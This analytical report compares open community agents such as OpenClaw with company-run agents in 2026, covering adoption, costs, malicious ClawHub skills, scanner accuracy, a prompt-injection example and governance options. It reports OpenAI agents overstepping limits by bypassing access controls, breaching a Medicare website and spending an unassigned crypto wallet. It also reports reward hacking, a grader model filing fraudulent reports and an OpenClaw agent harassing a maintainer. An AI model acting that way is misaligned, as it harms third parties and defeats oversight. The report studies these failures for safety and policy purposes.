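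Kakao nevertheless decided that its customers' agents could be useful to it. Digital Today's *Kakao PlayMCP supports integration with open source AI OpenClaw* reports that the company later connected OpenClaw to PlayMCP, its platform for agent tools. The platform includes Kakao's calendar, maps, gift shop and music service, along with about 200 tools from outside developers. Only Kakao can offer this kind of adaptation, because OpenClaw's volunteers cannot give an agent access to a Kakao calendar without the company's cooperation.

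Anthropic announced that Naver had instead introduced Claude Code throughout its engineering organisation, where thousands of engineers use it. Claude Code can also read files and run commands, so Naver was evidently willing to give an agent those powers. It may have preferred a commercial agent because that comes with a contract and a supplier to hold responsible, which a free download lacks. Company bans like this can move employees from community agents to those of large firms without reducing the overall use of agents.

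Governments elsewhere in Asia generally warned users without banning the software. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, published advice about OpenClaw's risks in February. Hong Kong's privacy regulator followed on 16 March, according to Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner* (2026). In May, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore acknowledged in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) that agents offer real productivity gains, and pointed readers to a government case study on deploying OpenClaw responsibly. A small company in Singapore could therefore use official guidance to run the software, while a Chinese state bank would have needed permission.

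The evidence from Africa is better for open-weight models than for agents. DeepSeek became more widely used there in the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*. The Decoder, citing the same research, reports that use of DeepSeek was two to four times as high in Africa as elsewhere. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, which removes one of the main obstacles for users with low incomes. But most of these users probably use the chatbot on DeepSeek's servers, so they benefit from the company's low prices without running the model themselves or having an agent that acts for them.

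### What the international figures measure

Microsoft publishes the most detailed regular estimates of AI use by country. It estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in each period, starting from anonymous data on the use of its own software. The method adjusts for differences in access to computers and for use on phones (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). The table combines Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with second-quarter results from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) and the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

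| Place | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The second-quarter figure for the Emirates comes from InfoQuest. IT之家 gives 70.1 per cent, apparently repeating the figure for the first quarter.

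Microsoft emphasises that the gap in AI use between the Global North and South widened from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026. But use grew at a similar percentage rate in both groups, so the ratio between them hardly changed. People in the North were 1.75 times as likely to use AI at the start of that period and 1.78 times as likely at the end.

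These figures count people who use generative AI, which is much easier than running an agent. Someone who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as someone who has an OpenClaw agent working all day. An agent's owner might not count at all if they talk to it through Telegram and never open an AI company's website or app. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) also reports greater uncertainty for Russia, Iran and parts of China, the country where OpenClaw caused the most excitement.

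Other measures have different gaps. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses web traffic data from the analytics company Similarweb, which avoids relying on Microsoft's software but would also miss agents that call models directly. OpenRouter's data cover agents, but its rankings show where the models come from, not where the agents' owners are. Download counts for open-weight models have the same limitation and, like npm's figures, count downloads rather than people.

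Contributors are even harder to locate. GitHub's counts of pushes, which are uploads of new code, give a rough idea of programming activity by country. According to Microsoft, pushes from Japan rose 129 per cent in the year to early 2026, compared with 78 per cent worldwide, as models became better at Japanese. But this doesn't show that Japan gained programmers, because a programmer with an AI agent can push code far more often than before. The figures also don't show whether any programmers in Japan worked on open agents.

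The production of AI models is much more concentrated than their use. Microsoft's 2025 *AI Diffusion Report* found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, Britain, Canada and Israel. Israel's best model was 11 months behind the frontier, so countries other than the United States and China can produce good models. But those two countries had 86 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity. OpenClaw's core code is more international, because its maintainers include employees of Tencent and of American companies. This gives Chinese companies some influence over the code, though far less than they have over the models that OpenClaw's agents call.

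### What a free agent costs

People who download a free harness still have to pay for the model. The effect of income is easiest to see with identical use in two countries. Suppose the owners of two OpenClaw agents, one in the United States and one in India, each give their agent ten tasks a day. At 15 cents a task, the average for OpenClaw in *Harness-Bench*, the monthly bill is the same for both:

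```
10 tasks a day × 30 days × $0.15 = $45 a month
```

The calculation uses monthly incomes of $7,200 in the United States and $240 in India, round figures close to each country's economic output per person. The table repeats it for a model at a tenth of the price, for Kimi K3 at the 53 cents a task estimated earlier, and for $750 a month, the low end of the Forrester analyst's costs with Claude.

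| Use | Monthly cost | Share of income, United States | Share of income, India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, model at a tenth of the average price | $4.50 | 0.06% | 1.9% |
| 300 tasks, average price | $45 | 0.6% | 19% |
| 300 tasks, Kimi K3 | $159 | 2.2% | 66% |
| Demanding workload, Claude | $750 | 10% | 313% |

The $45 could be a minor expense for the American, but it would take nearly a fifth of an average income for the Indian. But early users in India, such as software engineers, often earn much more than the average and may be able to afford an agent. Open agents can therefore spread among a country's professionals long before most of its people can use them.

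The agent is also worth less to someone on a low wage. If each owner works 160 hours a month, the American earns $45 an hour and the Indian $1.50. An agent that saves ten minutes on a task saves $7.50 of the American's time and 25 cents of the Indian's. At 15 cents a task both gain, but at 53 cents the Indian would be better off doing it by hand. A cheaper model can therefore make an agent worthwhile in places where a stronger model would lose money.

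This gives Chinese model companies an opportunity abroad. IDC, a market research company, estimated that the main Chinese models cost between a sixth and a tenth as much per token as their foreign competitors. The estimate predates DeepSeek's price rise in August, which will have reduced the difference for that company. Low prices matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may call its model many times to complete one task.

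Running a model at home avoids the charge per token but requires better hardware. At an assumed price of $600, a graphics card that can run a model such as Qwen3.8-27B would cost the American two and a half days' income and the Indian two and a half months'. The card also needs a computer and reliable electricity.

Many people lack even internet access or basic digital skills. According to Microsoft, 66 per cent of people in the Global South use the internet, compared with 90 per cent in the Global North. Among internet users, 23 per cent in the South and 31 per cent in the North used AI in early 2026. Counting only internet users narrows the gap in AI use from 12 points to about 7, so lack of internet access accounts for a large part of the gap but leaves much of it unexplained. A lack of skills may explain some of the rest, since only 48 per cent of people in the South have basic digital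 skills. OpenClaw requires more skill than a chatbot, as the queue in Shenzhen showed.

Language also affects how much people use AI. Microsoft found that use is lower than income alone would predict in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages appear rarely in training data. This can change quickly as models improve. Use in South Korea rose after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than earlier models. On a standard test of knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o reduced the difference to 9 points, and on a harder test GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. OpenClaw's volunteers can translate menus and write local skills, but they depend on model developers to make the models better at a language.

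For countries with little money for computing, the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends "small AI", meaning cheap systems for particular tasks that people adapt to local languages and needs. An agent that helps a clinic manage appointments in one language doesn't need a frontier model. Open weights and open harnesses suit this approach because local programmers can change both. Small models also gain the most from a good harness, so these programmers' work could improve a small model more than an expensive one.

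Some people can afford an agent but cannot obtain the model they want. A customer without a bank card that works for foreign purchases may be unable to open an account. Companies exclude whole countries, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with China, and governments can also restrict sales. *Anthropic Lands in South Korea Amid Fallout from Mythos Export Controls* (Yoo, 2026) reports that US export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were causing controversy when the company opened its Seoul office in June 2026. A Korean user who lost access to those models could keep the same OpenClaw installation and switch to a downloaded model, but it would be weaker.

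## What has gone wrong with community-built and company-built agents

OpenClaw owners can change models without asking anyone, but they can also install skills that nobody has checked. Critics argue that this makes community agents more dangerous than company agents, because a company can review its software before release and is easier to hold responsible. Community agents did cause plenty of trouble in 2026, but some of the year's most serious known cases involved agents that OpenAI was running internally, and the company took months to notice many of those cases.

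*Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, by Li and colleagues, describes four kinds of risk: prompt injection, malicious extensions, badly secured installations, and "harmful misoperation", in which an agent misreads a vague request and does damage without any attacker. Prompt injection and misoperation depend heavily on the model, which usually comes from a company even when volunteers wrote the harness. The risks from extensions and installations depend more on how a community distributes its software.

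### Malicious skills on ClawHub

An agent follows a skill's text as instructions, using whatever access its owner has granted. In early 2026 anyone could publish a skill on ClawHub without review, and attackers exploited this in a campaign known as ClawHavoc. Many of their skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and led owners to install software that stole passwords. *ASTELD* (Li et al.) reports that the security company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and identified 341, about 12 per cent, as malicious. Later reports put the number of malicious skills at 1,184.

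The later total doesn't mean that the malicious share rose, because the registry was growing fast. The 1,184 malicious skills would be 3.5 per cent of the number on ClawHub in late March. Both totals also count skills rather than victims, so a skill that nobody installed counts as much as one used to rob a thousand people.

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang examined how well people and software were checking the registry. In 91 days between March and June, ClawHub grew by 95 per cent, from 33,399 skills to 65,175. Public feedback did not keep up. In June, 77.86 per cent of skills had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72 per cent had any comments. People may have read some of the skills that had no feedback, but a newcomer could not have known that.

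Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 readable skills for signs of twelve kinds of powerful access, such as running commands or using passwords, and found at least one in 85.06 per cent of them. About 58 per cent showed signs of running commands and 57 per cent of using the network. Such signs don't make a skill dangerous, since a calendar skill has to use the network, but they are so common that a malicious skill would not stand out by asking for this access. Skills without feedback showed slightly fewer signs than those with comments, so they were not obviously riskier.

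Reviewers could cover 46.93 per cent of ClawHub's 62.3 million downloads by first checking the most popular tenth of its skills, about 6,500. But the least popular half still had almost 12 million downloads. Among skills published before the March count, those with more downloads were less likely to remain on the registry in July, although authors may remove skills for many reasons besides safety.

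### What the scanners missed

ClawHub displays results from three automated scanners. One uses a language model to judge each skill, another looks for suspicious patterns in the files without running them, and VirusTotal combines the verdicts of many antivirus products. All three gave a result for 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. Most flags were labels of "suspicious" rather than "malicious". The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious.

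To find out how often the scanners were right, Xiong and Zhang needed the exact files behind each result. ClawHub's public archive of skill files went offline during the study, so they used a copy from March. Only 276 skills in that copy had complete files matching the version the scanners had checked. Two people with software security experience reviewed 180 of these without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 raised a definite concern that a person should investigate. Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent all 276 skills. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent intervals.

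| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' flagged skills that it caught | Share of its flags that reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% (53–70%) | 67.40% (56–78%) |
| Pattern search | 21.67% (17–27%) | 74.84% (57–92%) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19–31%) | 50.74% (39–63%) |

The best scanner would have missed about 39 of every 100 skills that the reviewers flagged. The reviewers also flagged 24 per cent of the skills that all three scanners had passed.

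These rates apply only to the 276 skills, which had not changed since March. Newer or frequently updated skills may be quite different, so 24 per cent of the 37,842 skills that all three scanners passed, or about 9,100, is not a reliable estimate of the undetected threats on ClawHub. The reviewers were also looking for any serious concern, including careless handling of private data, and not only for deliberate attacks, so the scanners could be better at catching outright malware than these figures suggest.

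### Exposed installations and default settings

Anyone who runs OpenClaw at home is also responsible for securing it. Sophos, a security company, cited research suggesting that more than 30,000 installations were exposed on the internet, meaning that strangers could reach them. The figure does not measure break-ins.

OpenClaw's own code had flaws too. Li and colleagues report in *ASTELD* that public trackers listed more than 100 security advisories for the project by April 2026, including nine that appeared within four days in March. One flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, could have let a malicious website hijack the connection to an owner's agent. The number of advisories was probably high both because the software was badly made and because its code had suddenly become some of the most closely watched in the world.

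In August, version 2.0 made OpenClaw easier to install, but The Register, a technology news site, criticised its default settings. The sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what untrusted code can reach, was off by default. OpenClaw stored passwords and access keys without encryption, a weakness the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, had already identified in an earlier version. The new shared sessions lacked firm limits on access to files and the network. More broadly, the reviewer complained that more people could now run a powerful tool without first making it safe.

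OpenClaw does not seem to have answered the review directly. The release did include security improvements, which TechSpot lists while confirming that the sandbox stays off by default:

- Owners can enter a password or key without it appearing in the conversation or reaching the model.
- The installer shows where a plug-in came from before adding it.
- Owners can restrict the agent's file access to one workspace.
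- A one-time approval expires if the automated task it covers starts to behave differently.

These features protect people who know how to use them. In January, one maintainer warned that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous" for anyone who could not use a command line, but version 2.0's simpler installer made it easier for those people to start. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune in February that OpenClaw documented its risks but most ordinary users were unlikely to understand them fully, and that the access that made an agent useful also made it dangerous. A company that sells agents has to make the same trade-off between usefulness and safety, but it can choose safer settings for all its customers at once, whereas OpenClaw's foundation can set a default but cannot stop owners from changing it.

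### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Some community agents caused trouble without a malicious skill or an intruder. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and connected it to websites for agents. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on the dating site MoltMatch and was screening possible matches. Luo had not asked for this and said the profile did not represent him accurately. But he had given the agent a broad instruction to explore and the means to open accounts. This is close to what Li and colleagues call harmful misoperation.

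A more hostile case also dates from February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice against AI contributors. Someone who later came forward anonymously as the agent's operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh had little way of telling whether the agent had turned a routine rejection into a personal attack without supervision, or whether a person had used it to harass him and avoid blame.

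Websites built for agents added risks. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in late January. Within days, the news site 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent's account. The flaw was in Moltbook rather than OpenClaw, but it could affect OpenClaw owners whose agents read the site, because an intruder could have posted instructions under the name of an agent that others had reason to trust.

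*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) reports that 18.4 per cent of 39,026 posts contained language that might prompt other agents to act. Manik and Wang counted any post containing a listed word, such as "use", "run" or "should", so harmless advice about keeping a diary could be counted. Replies to these posts were more likely to include warnings than replies to other posts. The data do not show whether any agent followed the instructions, and journalists had shown that people could post on Moltbook while posing as agents. The study therefore gives little indication of how often agents led one another into harm.

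### OpenAI's own agents

The best-documented failures of company-built agents come from OpenAI. In July 2026, its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. OpenAI then set up a page to disclose unauthorised actions by its models. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 cases by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June.

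In one case, a government website refused an internal model's request, and the model got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, which OpenAI later sold to the public, made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical or permitted, and the model went ahead anyway. The reasoning about the wallet described the money as "effectively abandoned".

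The Medicare breach began when OpenAI gave an internal agent the ordinary task of researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute. It then exploited a weakness in a Medicare statistics website run by the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public information. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) summarises documents that the government later released to parliament, which show that news of the breach spread slowly.

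| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia uses for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the weakness exists | 88 |
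| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

Services Australia took a day and a half to notice the email, but OpenAI was responsible for nearly all of the delay. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) describes similar intrusions in the United States.

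Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has suggested how training could encourage such behaviour. Reinforcement learning often uses an automated grader to score a model's attempts. If a model gets the answer by breaking into a website and the grader checks only the answer, the model is rewarded for the break-in. Bengio thinks this may explain the attack on Hugging Face. The hospital case fits this explanation, because the grader marked some of the model's answers correct and did not consistently flag how the model had obtained them. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model acting as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

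If a model has learned in training to get around obstacles, it may do the same in any harness that gives it the necessary tools, whether volunteers or a company wrote the harness. An agent's owner could reduce the damage by limiting those tools, but could not undo the training of a closed model.

### Finding and reporting failures

People outside OpenClaw's project found many of its problems because they could inspect its code and its skill registry. Koi Security did not need the foundation's permission to audit ClawHub. OpenAI's training runs are private, so an outsider can usually discover a failure only if it leaves traces elsewhere. OpenAI's agents left such traces when they wrote about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received around 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*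 (2026) recounts how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages and published a report on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such cases. According to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026), OpenAI published the first six reports under those rules within two weeks.

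OpenAI keeps records of its agents' runs, which makes failures much easier to detect. It found the Medicare breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and it could read the reasoning that preceded each action. OpenClaw's foundation receives little more than a version check from most installations. If a home agent downloaded data it should not have, the owner might never notice and the foundation would have no records to search. Company-built agents may therefore appear worse partly because their failures are more likely to be found.

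Open projects can also become less transparent. Xiong and Zhang lost access to ClawHub's file archive and found that the registry had stopped showing the text of users' comments and showed only a count. Later researchers cannot fully repeat their work from the live site.

### Repair and responsibility

A company can repair its systems quickly once it knows what is wrong. OpenAI says it has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading, and extended monitoring to all such runs. It could make these changes without asking anyone else. By contrast, when OpenClaw's maintainers fix a flaw, each owner still has to install the new version. Removing a malicious skill from ClawHub may protect future users, but it does not recover passwords the skill has already stolen.

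OpenClaw's openness also lets owners fix problems without waiting for the foundation. They can turn on the sandbox, delete a skill or switch to a harness with stricter isolation, such as NanoClaw. Customers of a closed agent have to rely on its maker to correct the fault and to say honestly whether it has.

Responsibility is much clearer when one company runs the agent. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the OpenAI agent's breach of the Medicare website "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to members of the Australian parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). By November the government was planning a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots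 AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

No single organisation could have answered for ClawHavoc in the same way. The attackers wrote the skills, ClawHub distributed them, owners installed them, and the models those owners had chosen followed the skills' instructions. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability for the software. Almost every skill on ClawHub is linked to a named account, but the name does not necessarily identify a real person. Shambaugh had the same problem with MJ Rathbun, whose operator remained anonymous.

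Even when a company controls an agent, the victim of a failure may not learn of it promptly. For nearly three months after the Medicare breach, Services Australia did not know it had a weakness to repair. Shambaugh, by contrast, could read the attack on him as soon as the agent published it.

### Why the incidents do not give a failure rate

Comparing the number of known incidents would not show which agents are safer. That number depends on how much the agents do and how often people discover and report the harm, as well as on how often harm occurs:

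```
reported cases = tasks × share that cause harm × share of harm that is found and reported
```

Suppose community agents and company agents each carry out ten million tasks and cause serious harm in ten of them. If people report eight of the community cases and two of the company ones, the community agents will look four times as dangerous even though the risk is the same.

None of the three terms is known for OpenClaw. Its website's figure of half a million systems would make Sophos's 30,000 exposed installations 6 per cent of the total, but the two figures come from different sources and may not refer to the same date. An installation abandoned after an afternoon would also count the same as one that works all day. Nobody knows how many tasks these agents complete, or how often they have done something their owners have not discovered, such as creating a dating profile.

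If "billions" means at least two billion runs, OpenAI's 19 published cases amount to less than one per 100 million. But these are only the cases that OpenAI found and chose to publish, and one case can involve many actions, as the 17,000 wiki posts show. Most of the cases known in detail also come from internal training and testing, sometimes with the usual safeguards removed, whereas OpenClaw's incidents happened while people were using it. Even a complete count would therefore be of little use for judging customers' use of Codex. Nor can OpenAI's rate be applied to other companies, which may have found fewer failures, looked less carefully or published less.

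Unreviewed publishing made ClawHavoc possible, and OpenClaw's defaults leave inexperienced owners less protected than they could be. A company that reviewed skills and ran every agent on its own servers could prevent much of this. OpenAI had this kind of central control, but its agents still broke into other organisations' systems. The break-ins did limited known harm, but they required skill and persistence that an older or weaker model might not have had.

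A fair test would run the same model in a community harness and a company harness, each with its default settings, and count harmful actions on the same tasks. *Harness-Bench* comes close because it gives no credit to an agent that takes a prohibited action. However, its fixed tasks do not reproduce a registry of skills uploaded by strangers or an owner's failure to turn on the sandbox.

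## Who can control agents that anyone can run

OpenClaw's foundation can recommend the sandbox but cannot make an owner turn it on. Other organisations that an agent relies on have more power over it, because the agent stops working or loses some abilities if they refuse to serve it. Each of these organisations is a control point, and an agent depends on fewer of them when its model runs on the owner's machine.

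### The same agent with two different models

Suppose two people run OpenClaw at home with the same skills, calendar and WhatsApp connection. One agent calls Anthropic's Claude, while the other runs Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-27B on its owner's graphics card.

| Control point | Agent that calls Claude | Agent that runs Qwen3.8-27B at home |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Anthropic can refuse a request, limit use or close the account | Alibaba cannot withdraw the copy or see what the agent does |
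| Hosting | A cloud company runs the model's servers and could stop | The owner's computer does all the work |
| Skill registry | ClawHub can remove a skill, but not copies already installed | The same |
| Connected services | WhatsApp and the calendar service can block the agent | The same |
| Payment | A bank can block the agent's purchases and the payments for Claude | A bank can block the agent's purchases |
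| Owner | Can change the agent's permissions or switch it off | The same |

Running the model at home removes the model provider and the hosting company as control points. A provider such as Anthropic receives every prompt sent to its model, so it could notice that an agent was planning a fraud. The remaining control points each cover only part of what the agent does. The calendar service receives a request for Friday's events and the bank processes a payment, but only the owner can see how the two fit together.

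In June 2026, a US government order showed how much power a model provider has over agents that run on its models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, according to Lawfare. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody that night (Kahn, 2026). The government withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. For up to 18 days, Americans whose OpenClaw agents ran on Fable 5 had to use another model, even though the order restricted access only for foreign nationals.

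The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download under the same permissive licence as OpenClaw. Neither government could have recalled the downloaded copies by writing to Z.ai.

The largest open-weight models fall between the two columns of the table. Kimi K3 is too large for a home computer, so most of its users depend on a hosting company that can monitor requests and close accounts. But if one host refuses them, they can try another, perhaps in a different country. As small models improve, home computers will also be able to do what now needs a server, and their owners won't depend on a host.

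### Rules that the owner sets

Owners have finer controls than the off switch. In comparing eight agent platforms for *ASTELD*, Li and colleagues found none that combined running on the owner's machine with security good enough for a large company. Nvidia designed NemoClaw, its package for OpenClaw, to fill that gap. ET Newsroom's *The Speed Is the Story*, an article from the University of Texas at Austin, explains that NemoClaw's OpenShell component keeps the agent in a sandbox and enforces a written policy on files, network connections and data. For the scheduling agent, a simplified policy might look like this:

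```
files:    read and write the agent's own folder; nothing else
network:  calendar service and WhatsApp; nothing else
model:    local model for personal data
          remote model for everything else
```

Suppose a malicious calendar invitation contains hidden instructions to upload the owner's files to a stranger's website. The model may follow them and produce the tool call. OpenShell checks the address against the policy and refuses the connection, regardless of what the model outputs. The last two lines of the policy correspond to a "privacy router", which lets an organisation use a frontier model such as Claude without sending it all of the organisation's data.

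The policy must still allow whatever the task requires, so an agent that may send WhatsApp messages can send an insulting one, or send anything in its own folder to the wrong person. An employer can impose a policy on its staff, which ET Newsroom compares to the way companies already grant, audit and revoke employees' access to systems. These controls protect owners from their agents, but they do little to protect other people from the owners, because a criminal who runs an agent at home can write a policy that allows everything or not install NemoClaw.

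### Duties on the companies that train frontier models

Many proposals therefore focus on the developers of the strongest models. These developers are few, they can afford extensive testing, and only they can change how a closed model behaves. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems partly because of how OpenAI had trained them. If a developer corrects such a fault before release, the correction reaches every agent that uses the model, including those whose owners never change the settings.

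Once a model's weights are public, users can remove the developer's safeguards. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May 2026 in which safeguards were quickly and easily removed from open-weight models. If the law covers only the leading closed models, someone who wants the same capabilities without safeguards can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. In mid-2026, that took four to seven months in cybersecurity.

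In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August that the White House's voluntary reviews of advanced models would cover the best American products but no open models. They relied on three anonymous people who knew the policy, which the White House had not yet published.

One writer for Tech Policy Press argues that the reviews should also cover open-weight models. People can remove a closed model's safeguards too, for example by training it further, and nobody excludes closed models for that reason. The comparison is fair for casual users, because even a removable safeguard may stop them. It is weaker for a determined attacker, because a closed model's provider can detect the tampering and close the account.

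### Liability for people who deploy agents

Courts could instead make the people who deploy agents pay for the harm those agents cause. Deployers choose an agent's task, tools and permissions, and usually know better than a regulator what could go wrong. Liability also works the same way whether the model is open or closed.

Courts and legislatures have already rejected the argument that an AI system is to blame for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case, such as that the defendant was careless.

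Liability encourages care only if victims can find the owner and the owner can pay. Suppose a safeguard costs an owner $200 a year in money and inconvenience, and halves a 1 per cent annual chance of doing $100,000 of damage. If victims can identify the owner in only one case in five, the sums are:

```
fall in expected harm        = (1% − 0.5%) × $100,000 = $500
fall in the owner's own risk = 20% × $500             = $100
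```

The safeguard benefits society by more than it costs, but an owner who considers only the risk of paying damages will not buy it. The same is true of an owner whom victims can always identify but who has only $20,000. MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator had little to fear from a lawsuit, and many operators live in other countries.

Suing the software's developers would often be easier, but could drive volunteers away. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so a company can be liable for a defective agent even if it was not careless. To avoid deterring volunteers, the rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the defect, not the volunteers.

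### Identity, logs and registration

Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed ways to make agents traceable. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), they discuss identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, monitoring of its behaviour as it happens, and logs for use after something goes wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds systems for tying an agent's actions to a person or company and for reversing harmful ones. An agent that buys train tickets might use an identifier in this way:

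1. An issuer, such as a bank, checks the owner's identity and gives the agent a digital certificate.
2. The agent uses the certificate to sign each request it sends to the ticket seller.
3. The seller checks that the signature is valid and that the issuer has not cancelled the certificate, then records the request.
4. If the agent commits fraud, the seller shows the record to a court, which can order the issuer to name the owner. The issuer can also cancel the certificate, so that other sellers refuse the agent.

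This works equally well for Claude and for a Qwen model run at home, because the seller doesn't need to know which model produced the request. It uses the control points that remain when the model provider is no longer involved. It also helps with liability, because an owner whom victims can identify has more reason to pay for the $200 safeguard.

But a dishonest owner can tell the agent to log in to the website pretending to be a person. To stop this, the seller would have to demand identification from everyone, including people, which would reduce anonymous use of the internet. Chan and colleagues warn of risks to privacy and of concentrated power. If two or three large companies issued most certificates, they could shut out community agents by refusing to register them.

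Registers are also attractive targets for attackers. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports that the exposed database at Moltbook contained 1.5 million access tokens. If a register were secured that poorly, the wrong owner could appear responsible for an intruder's actions.

### Restricting the release of powerful weights

A developer has full control over a model's weights until it publishes them and almost none afterwards. People who want to restrict releases therefore see publication as the last practical opportunity to prevent misuse. They also argue that a safety review means little if a model that fails it can appear online anyway. The Tech Policy Press writer who wants reviews of open models cites one that answered a user who said they planned to start a pandemic. The writer concludes that governments must find a way to restrict dangerous weights.

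In 2026, American officials considered the narrower measure of banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Several of them also threatened to use the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not send controlled technology to without a licence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | A government panel approves adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration holds off |
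| 20 July | Axios reports that officials are considering action against Chinese open models |
| 23 July | A White House official accuses Moonshot of large-scale distillation, and the Treasury secretary threatens sanctions |
| 24 July | Technology companies publish an open letter against restrictions |
| 27 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3's weights, and Anthropic publishes its position |
| September | Congress advances a bill to promote American open models |
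| Mid-October | The administration has still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation |

Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, attributes the June delay to a wish to avoid friction with Beijing. In September, Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

Organizations as different as Microsoft, Palantir and Mozilla signed NVIDIA's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories admit that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable models that they can run and adapt. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined within days, leaving Anthropic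 as the only major laboratory that had not signed, according to Masnick (2026). Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. NVIDIA, for example, sells chips that run them.

Hugging Face's experience that month supports the letter's point about defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because a request full of real attack commands looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a victim. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Uren cites this case to argue against a ban, though he also expects open-weight models to be capable of such attacks before long.

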